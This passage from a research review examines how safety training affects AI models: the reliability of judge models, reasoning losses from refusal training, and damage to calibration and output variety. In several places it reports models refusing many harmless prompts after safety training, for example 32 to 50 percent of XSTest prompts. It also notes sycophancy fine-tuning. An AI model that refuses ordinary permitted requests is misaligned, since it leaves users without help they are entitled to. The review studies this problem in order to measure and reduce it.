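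The choice of judge mattered less for comparisons. Martorell and colleagues measured how refusals of requests to take power from someone else changed when they altered the request, for example by giving the user a different nationality. The two judges agreed on the direction of the change in 71 of 75 comparisons. This is encouraging for anyone who uses one judge for both the baseline and the safer model, but a safety intervention may alter the responses that judges disagree about. If it teaches a model to offer safer alternatives instead of refusing outright, one judge may count many more of the new responses as refusals than the other.

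Combining several judges helps in some tasks. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity, the average deviation from human ratings fell by more than a third. But in *PowerBench*, a majority vote of the three best judges matched people on 85% of responses, slightly less than each judge did alone. Averaging can cancel out mistakes that differ between judges, but not mistakes they share, such as a bias toward ethical refusals.

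### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label a sample of answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Let $q$ be the share of answers the judge passes, $s$ the share of good answers it passes, and $f$ the share of bad answers it passes. The true share of good answers is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the polite model in the worked example, this gives (0.8375 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 75%, which is correct. But the evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each model. An evaluator who reused the baseline's $f$ of 20% for the polite model would get 85%, and would wrongly report a gain of 5 points.

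Subtracting the average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels is often simpler. Suppose people label 400 random answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and the judge scores so many more that its sampling error is negligible. On average, the judge agrees with the human labels for the baseline but scores the safer model 8.75 points too high. The corrected loss is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4.7. The 800 human labels alone would give ±5.8, so the judge's thousands of verdicts narrow the interval by only about a fifth. Even with the judge, narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 9,000 human labels for each model.

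*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* presents a more elaborate correction for pairwise verdicts. It uses human choices to find groups of comparisons in which the judge is overconfident or underconfident, including groups nobody specified in advance, and adjusts the judge's confidence in each. On 73,900 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, this raised the judge's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer from 63% to 69%, but it still got almost a third of the pairs wrong.

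Such corrections are weakest for rare kinds of answer. Ethical refusals made up 2.6% of the answers in Pasch's data, so a random sample of 400 answers would contain about ten refusals. As with rare requests in chat logs, the evaluator can label extra refusals and give each one less weight.

### When people disagree

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but the three annotators in *PowerBench* all agreed on only 72% of responses. Some of the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, which make a loss look smaller. If people mislabel 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a fall in the share of good answers from 80% to 75% appears in their labels as a fall from 74% to 70%. Correcting the judge to match these labels gives a loss of 4 points instead of 5. More annotators per answer would reduce this error.

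Adding annotators won't help if they share the judge's bias. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Using satisfaction as the human label to correct the judge would therefore reward a model for inventing answers. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, although the user still didn't get an answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. Annotators might therefore rate a polite answer highly even if it omits the one step they needed. Asking them whether an answer is correct and contains what the user needs should produce better labels than asking whether they like it, provided they know the subject well enough to tell.

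People can also disagree because they want different things. A nurse may find a warning about a drug's dose a waste of time, while a worried parent may find it the most useful part of the answer. A majority vote would count one of them as wrong, so the measured loss would depend on how many nurses and parents were in the sample. Reporting the loss separately for each group avoids this, but it requires enough labels from each group.

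## Does safety training weaken reasoning?

Safety training can badly weaken a model's reasoning, but it doesn't have to. In one well-known experiment, training a model on 1,000 examples of refusals erased everything it had gained from learning to reason. Later experiments with other models and training methods found losses of a few points or none. Most of these experiments test models on mathematics, science and coding problems with definite answers, so the biases of judge models matter much less than they do for advice or writing.

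### Why refusals could disrupt reasoning

Wang and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually have the same structure as ordinary chat models. Their reasoning ability comes from extra training, either on long worked solutions or through reinforcement learning. Safety training then changes the same parameters, so it can undo some of the effects of that extra training.

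Training on short refusals looks especially risky. Every example in the DirectRefusal dataset pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the reasoning before the refusal is always the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" A model trained on this might learn to recognise harmful requests, but it might also learn to stop reasoning early, even on a harmless geometry problem. Or it might write as much as before but make more mistakes, because the training disturbed parameters it needs for mathematics.

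### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied models trained first for reasoning and then for safety. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training Qwen 32B Instruct on worked solutions. They trained one copy on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal and another on 1,000 from SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length about a harmful request before responding. They trained each copy for five passes through its data, updating all parameters.

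The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The safety test used a classifier to assess the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
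| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points, to below that of the original Qwen model, which had never learned to reason at length. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. It solved three fewer problems on AIME, which could easily be chance, and 21 fewer on MATH500, which is probably a real loss.

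Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models built on Qwen 32B. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8 points and the other model's by 1. SafeChain also did not make LIMO safer: its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### What the design leaves open

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment can't support so strong a conclusion because it has no control for the effect of short, repetitive training data. One such control would be a copy of the model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief reasoning. If that copy had also lost 31 points, the brevity would have caused the loss, not the safety content. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban conclude more cautiously that researchers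 should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is inevitable.

The safety data also contained no mathematics, so nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for continuing to reason well. A developer can instead train on safety and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of a final training stage for R1 that was meant to improve both harmlessness and reasoning. They also acknowledge that their results may not hold for reinforcement learning. The benchmark scores don't show whether the model got problems wrong or refused to try them.

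Even the size of the loss is uncertain. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 32B model on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. Its GPQA score of 35.4% almost exactly matched the earlier result, but its MATH500 score was 74.4%, compared with 48.8% in the first experiment. The first paper's lead researcher worked on both, so the second team is unlikely to have misunderstood the recipe. Chance differences in training or a change in scoring could explain the gap.

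### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Imitating unfamiliar text probably takes larger changes to the parameters. To avoid this, they have the model rewrite each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words, then train it on the rewritten versions. They keep the original wherever the rewrite is too long or starts commenting on the task.

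They tested this on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal and two other datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning in STAR-1 refers to safety policies, while the reasoning in R1-ACT follows a fixed three-part assessment of the request. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
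|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, leaving a 9-point gap. It helped much less with STAR-1. On the 32B model, rewriting raised the average reasoning score from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training, but safe answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 91.6% to 82.0%. Some of the recovered reasoning may therefore reflect weaker safety training.

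The best evidence for their explanation comes from an experiment with 600 examples in which they varied only the share of rewritten text. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewriting to 66.4% with all of the text rewritten. When they instead increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. The two runs with 600 original examples should have had the same accuracy but differed by almost 13 points, though both trends are much larger than that.

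Xie and colleagues also show that the models with the worst reasoning wrote mathematics answers that differed most from the original model's. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has become worse at mathematics will write different answers whatever made it worse.

Much of the safety data may be unnecessary. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%. But using less data didn't prevent over-refusal. The model answered all of the harmless prompts in XSTest before training on those ten examples, and only about half of them afterward.

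### Changing less of the model

Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used DirectRefusal without rewriting it and avoided most of the loss. They used LoRA, a method that freezes each matrix of parameters $W$ and adds a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $r = 1$, training changes a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix by adjusting only 8,000 numbers instead of all 16 million. Training this way made three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did, and kept their accuracy in mathematics, science and coding close to the original. Full training had spread its changes over many more directions than refusal seems to need. The method did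 not give a good trade-off on a small chat model without reasoning training.

Rewriting the data and using LoRA both seem to work by keeping the model closer to where it started. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its method tries small random changes to the parameters, moves towards the ones that score well, and constantly pulls the model back towards its starting point. On VibeThinker-3B, this cut unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. The model had solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems before the training, and it lost one of them. Without the pull, it lost three and improved less in safety. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, it lost ten and its safety barely changed. Each result comes from a single training run, and the methods used different amounts of data, so the ranking is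 tentative.

### Training on safety and reasoning together

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tested the joint training that the Safety Tax experiment left out. After a brief warm-up on 100 examples, the model learned by reinforcement from its own responses to a mixture of harmful requests, mathematics, code and general questions. At each update, the method calculates the change that would most improve safety, $g_s$, and the one that would most improve reasoning, $g_r$. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

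$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected safety change is $(0, 0.8)$, which no longer pushes against reasoning. The guarantee holds only for small steps. The method also favours the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so it may give the least protection to the skills most at risk.

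Safety training made DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters much safer, and changed their average scores over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, respectively. The 7B model also kept its scores on two sets of professional tasks. But it solved 56 of 166 problems on the coding test LiveCodeBench, down from 66, a loss largely obscured in the average. In a separate test, it refused 22% of harmless prompts, up from 5%.

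Versions of the 7B model without parts of the method show how much each part contributed:

| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without the correction for conflicts | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 |

Joint training helped by only 2 to 4 points. Even without any reasoning data, the mathematics score fell by 2 points, compared with 43 in the Safety Tax experiment, so the other differences between the experiments must matter more than joint training. One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mostly from text it has written.

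The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The developers trained Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only safety, and the refusal rate on their safety test rose from 6.5% to 95.2%. Yet accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics test went from 65.6% to 66.3%, and coding and science scores fell by only 2 to 3 points. A model can evidently learn to refuse almost everything in one setting and still reason normally about mathematics. When the developers also rewarded helpfulness, the refusal rate fell back to 6.2%, but the score on GPQA, the science test, fell by 4.7 points. The report describes this model as retaining high general capability. The drop could be due to chance, because GPQA is a small test.

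### Some models are more fragile

The choice of model may explain much of the remaining difference. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, STAR-1 lowered the MATH500 score of s1.1-7B from 81.4% to 54.3%. When Sun, Liu and colleagues compared STAR-1 with their own method, it lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7B model only from 92.8% to 90.4%. The s1.1 models learned to reason from about 1,000 worked solutions, while DeepSeek's model learned from far more. Reasoning that took so little training to add may be easy to overwrite with 1,000 refusals. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. However, the Flexible Realignment results on GSM8K also showed a large loss in one model and little in another.

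Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report results for DirectRefusal on four other models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Average reasoning scores changed by between +1.9 and −4.7 points. Three of the models became only modestly safer against jailbreaks, so lighter training could explain why their reasoning changed so little. But the model that lost 4.7 points, a fraction of the loss that Huang and colleagues found, became much safer, with harmful answers on StrongReject falling from 54.0% to 0.6%. All four models also began refusing many harmless prompts, between 32% and 50% of those in XSTest, which was a much bigger loss than any decline in reasoning.

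### Shorter reasoning or worse reasoning?

A safer model may write less because it gives up early, or because it has stopped repeating itself. Final accuracy at a single setting can't tell these apart. Testing both models at several token budgets can. Suppose the results are:

| Limit on reasoning and answer | Baseline | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 40% | 60% |
| 4,000 tokens | 60% | 60% |
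| 16,000 tokens | 80% | 60% |

The safer model does better at the shortest token limit and worse at the longest. An evaluator who tested only the shortest limit would report a 20-point gain, and one who tested only the longest would report a 20-point loss. If the safer model had instead reached 80% at 4,000 tokens and stayed there at higher limits, its reasoning would be shorter, no worse, and cheaper for the user.

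Token limits probably affected some of the published scores. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of the chat model it was built from. It is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so many of its answers may have been cut off or unreadable to the scorer. Evaluators should report the share of unfinished answers separately. Latif and colleagues do this in safety tests, where unfinished answers make a model look safer than it is. VibeThinker-3B gave no final answer to 36% of the prompts in one test, and counting those as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.

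Sorting problems by the number of steps they need can show what kind of damage occurred. Suppose the baseline model gets each step right 99% of the time. One damaged model gets each step right 97% of the time, while another reasons as well as the baseline but spoils one answer in ten, for example by refusing or using the wrong format.

| Steps | Baseline | More errors per step | One answer in ten spoiled |
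|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 74% |

The damaged models look identical on five-step problems but score 20 points apart on twenty-step problems. Only the first model has a reasoning problem.

Repeated attempts separate a skill that has become unreliable from one that has gone. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

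$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that always solves the same half of the problems and a model that solves every problem half the time both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50% and the second solves 99.6%. If safety training lowers pass@1 but not pass@8, the model can still find the solutions, and a user who can check the answers can make up the loss by using more computing power. Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers to each question but used them only to estimate pass@1 more precisely.

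Long agentic tasks are the most demanding test of depth because small losses at each step compound. A useful summary is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If any mistake fails the task, that length is about 69 steps for a model that is 99% reliable at each step and 23 for one that is 97% reliable. None of the experiments above tested an agent over many steps.

### Do the results apply to frontier models?

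The large losses come from experiments on small open models, with brief training on refusals in a separate safety stage at the end. In Xie and colleagues' results, DirectRefusal lowered the average score on the three tests given to both models by 47 points for the 7B model but only 26 for the 32B model. Leading developers also train with far more data and computing power, and can mix safety training into the rest of training. The closest published comparison from one of them is OpenAI's experiment with beneficial-trait data, which found no loss in science or competition mathematics. Together, this evidence makes a loss as large as the one in the Safety Tax experiment unlikely in a frontier model.

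A small loss is harder to rule out. Sun, Liu and colleagues applied their method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, but the only general capability score they report for it is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MATH500 does require written reasoning, but it is now too easy to show a moderate loss in the strongest models.

Developers that keep a checkpoint from before safety training could settle the question by publishing scores for both versions at several token budgets. The results would take little space to report, since the Qwen team's comparison for its 4B model fits in a single table.

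## Does safety training damage calibration and variety?

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful. It may become as sure of wrong answers as of right ones, or give nearly the same answer each time someone asks for ideas. Post-training often has both effects. Most studies compare a pretrained model with a finished assistant, so it is largely unknown how much of the damage comes from safety training.

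### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

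Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Model A's average reported confidence is 82%, and model B's is 95%.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, more confident half | 50 | 96% | 47 (94%) |
| Model A, less confident half | 50 | 68% | 33 (66%) |
| Model B, more confident half | 50 | 98% | 41 (82%) |
| Model B, less confident half | 50 | 92% | 39 (78%) |

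Model A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.02. Model B's is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.14, or 0.15.

An ordinary benchmark would score both models at 80%. But suppose a company has someone check every answer with a confidence below 90%. With model A, the checker reads 50 answers and finds 17 of the 20 errors. With model B, no answer has a confidence below 90%, so the checker reads none and misses all 20 errors.

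*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, and that a model can push it towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. A third model that was right 80% of the time and reported 80% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0, but the company couldn't tell which answers to check. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.141, the third model 0.160 and model B 0.182.

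### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.60 on a multiple-choice question and the other letters a combined 0.15, its confidence in B is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities because the statement is itself text that the model has learned to write. For example, if people prefer a modest tone, training on their preferences could teach a model to say "I'm fairly sure" while its token probability stays at 99%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. Users see only the words, so measurements of token probabilities don't directly show how far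 an assistant misleads them.

Developers seldom publish either kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 described the effect of RLHF on calibration, but later releases did not include this. Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so adding a calibration score would usually require only the model's confidence in each answer.

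### Before and after post-training

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families with the finished versions that their makers released. These are five of the seven pairs they tested on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
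| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in every case, but calibration became much worse. Gemma 3 12B was overconfident in every group. After post-training, its average confidence was about 93%, although it got only 40% of the questions right. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

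Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference training tends to make a model put nearly all the probability on one answer, and that the model then does the same on multiple-choice questions, whether or not that option is right. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour it 60% of the time, but preference training tends to push the model much closer to 100%.

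### Repair by merging

Hu and colleagues then merged each finished model with its pretrained version, the technique other researchers had used to trace trade-offs between capability and safety. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, where a share of 0 is the pretrained model and 1 is the finished one. IFEval tests instruction following. ToxiGen tests toxicity, and a higher score means a safer model.

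| Share of the finished model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

An equal mix halves the calibration error and scores higher on MMLU-Pro than either of the models it combines. Hu and colleagues call such mixes better on both sides of the trade-off, which is true of accuracy and calibration on this test. But the equal mix follows instructions much less well than the finished model and loses the entire ToxiGen gain.

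Even a merge that gives the post-trained model a 0.9 share loses 28 of the 43 points gained on ToxiGen, and it recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration. A company could reduce average overconfidence by about as much by sending a random fifth of requests to the pretrained model, and its average ToxiGen score would be 78 instead of 58. Merging is much better than this random mix at instruction following, scoring 76 on IFEval against 66, so on this evidence it preserves some benefits of post-training well, but not safety.

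Hu and colleagues reply that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained one, which anyone can download. This argument applies only when the pretrained model is public. Every Qwen2.5 7B merge also scored 1 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, which slightly contradicts their safety claim, though the gap may be due to chance.

### Repair by further training

Xiao and colleagues instead trained finished models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. They compared this with temperature scaling, a standard remedy that divides a model's scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Temperature scaling makes the model less confident without changing which option it ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The ECE figures below are for new questions from the three collections used in training, and for ARC-Challenge,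 a science test not used in training.

| Model | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Further training | ARC: before | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

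Further training also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the familiar collections, and judge models rated the answers about as highly as before. But on ARC-Challenge, further training clearly beat temperature scaling for only two of the four models. Xiao and colleagues chose these models partly because they were badly calibrated. The official version of Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so severe damage is not inevitable.

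A more intensive version of the training raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left an ECE of 0.09. Xiao and colleagues say the model had crossed a threshold above which it can't be perfectly calibrated. They define the threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach, so the trade-off above it is true by definition, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model. When they trained only for low calibration error, the model achieved it by guessing and got 25% of four-option questions right. Evaluators should therefore report both calibration and accuracy. Xiao and colleagues' four measures did not cover safety, so evaluators should also repeat the safety tests after any repair.

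### How to measure variety

To measure variety, researchers ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. They use three main kinds of measure:

- **Distinct answers.** A person or a judge model sorts the answers by idea. If $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$, the effective number of ideas is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. If eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, the result is 1.9, so the three ideas provide about as much variety as two equally common ones.
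- **Token entropy.** This measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), average entropy was 1.48 for a pretrained model and 0.96 for its post-trained version.
- **Semantic spread.** Another model converts each answer into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance between the points shows how much the meanings differ.

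These measures can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured short stories by Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the version trained to reason, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while semantic spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would have shown a large gain in variety, even though the stories had become more similar in meaning.

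### How much narrower do the answers become?

Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through post-training. The Think version learned to reason from worked solutions by two other models, and the Instruct version then learned from a broader set of sources. The table gives the change in semantic spread at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's spread, averaged over 15 tasks.

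| Version | Imitation training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the spread on average but were much less accurate. In preregistered tests, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a decline at every stage for the older OLMo 2 7B.

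Some of the lost variety was worthless, because a model that makes fewer kinds of mistakes also gives less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On instruction following, 83% of the decline remained, so most of the loss was in useful variety. The share remaining was around 60% for mathematics and under 10% for the programming problems in HumanEval.

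Post-training can also reduce variety without lowering a quality score. On creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories to the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons. A writer who asked for 16 stories would generally get better ones, but fewer ideas to choose from.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that different companies' models have converged as well. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 for identical meaning. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

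Answers to unrelated questions make a weak baseline, since any two metaphors about time will share a subject and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. In the newer experiment, 80.5% of 750 metaphors compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects tested. Neither study collected answers from people, so they can't show whether models are less varied than human writers. Similarity among finished models also can't show which stage of training caused it.

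Users may be able to recover some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made only when the model is used can't restore it, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured variety. Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) cites another prompting method that recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. If these prompting results hold, training has suppressed many of the alternatives without erasing them.

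### Repeated answers as a warning sign

Variety also matters for detecting errors. Some systems ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. This fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten had essentially the same content for 1.0% of questions with the pretrained Qwen3 14B and 28.5% with the finished version. Disagreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions.

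Token entropy was still a weak signal of error there. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had higher entropy about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy worked better in mathematics, where one model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.4% to 93.2% when it answered only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

Voting among several answers similarly becomes less useful. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the Think version's by 0.4. The Think version still performed better, getting 93% right on the first attempt compared with the pretrained model's 56%.

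### When less variety is better

A model should give the same answer whenever someone asks for the boiling point of water, and decline whenever someone asks for help poisoning someone. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that safety and factual accuracy call for consistent answers, while creative work and the representation of different cultures call for varied ones. Averaging variety over all prompts would count consistent refusals as a loss. Evaluators should therefore measure variety only on harmless questions with many good answers, and exclude wrong answers where they can identify them.

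Variety in wording or meaning doesn't guarantee that a model represents the views people hold, so the spread of opinions should be measured separately. Hu and colleagues used SimBench, which scores how well a model predicts the range of answers that groups of people give. The pretrained model scored 7.7, the finished model 18.2 and the best merge 20.4. Post-training improved this skill even though it made the models overconfident.

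### How much of the damage comes from safety?

None of these comparisons isolates safety training, and the amount of damage varies greatly with the training recipe. Liu found that Qwen3 14B gave the same answer all ten times for 28.5% of questions, compared with 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for a Tulu 3 model.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary instruction tuning causes much of the harm to calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. However, both stages can include safety examples, so this finding doesn't establish whether those examples or the ordinary ones caused the damage.

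A few studies changed one ingredient at a time, but each leaves a gap:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) | Harmlessness data added to a reward model | Slightly underconfident instead of well calibrated |
| *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) | Safety examples added to 20,000 general instructions | No loss of general capability, but exaggerated caution with too many |
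| *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) | Helpfulness data alone, or with harmlessness data | More refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts |
| *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) | Reward for agreeing with the user | ECE rose by 0.006, which was not significant |

The 2022 result is the most relevant evidence, and it counts against overconfidence. But a reward model only predicts which answer people will prefer, so the result may not apply to an assistant's own answers. The test data also changed along with the training data. The sycophancy experiment has a suitable design, but it studied sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than safety training. Its increase of 0.006 is far smaller than the 0.27 to 0.62 that Hu and colleagues measured for post-training as a whole, but the experiment used only two passes of training on one 8-billion-parameter model,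 so it can't rule out a larger effect from more training.

Even less is known about how safety training affects variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers and says that making AI safe without this effect "remains understudied". Safety data could plausibly contribute to the narrowing. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites work in which reward models trained for safety penalised African American English, which could teach a model to avoid it.

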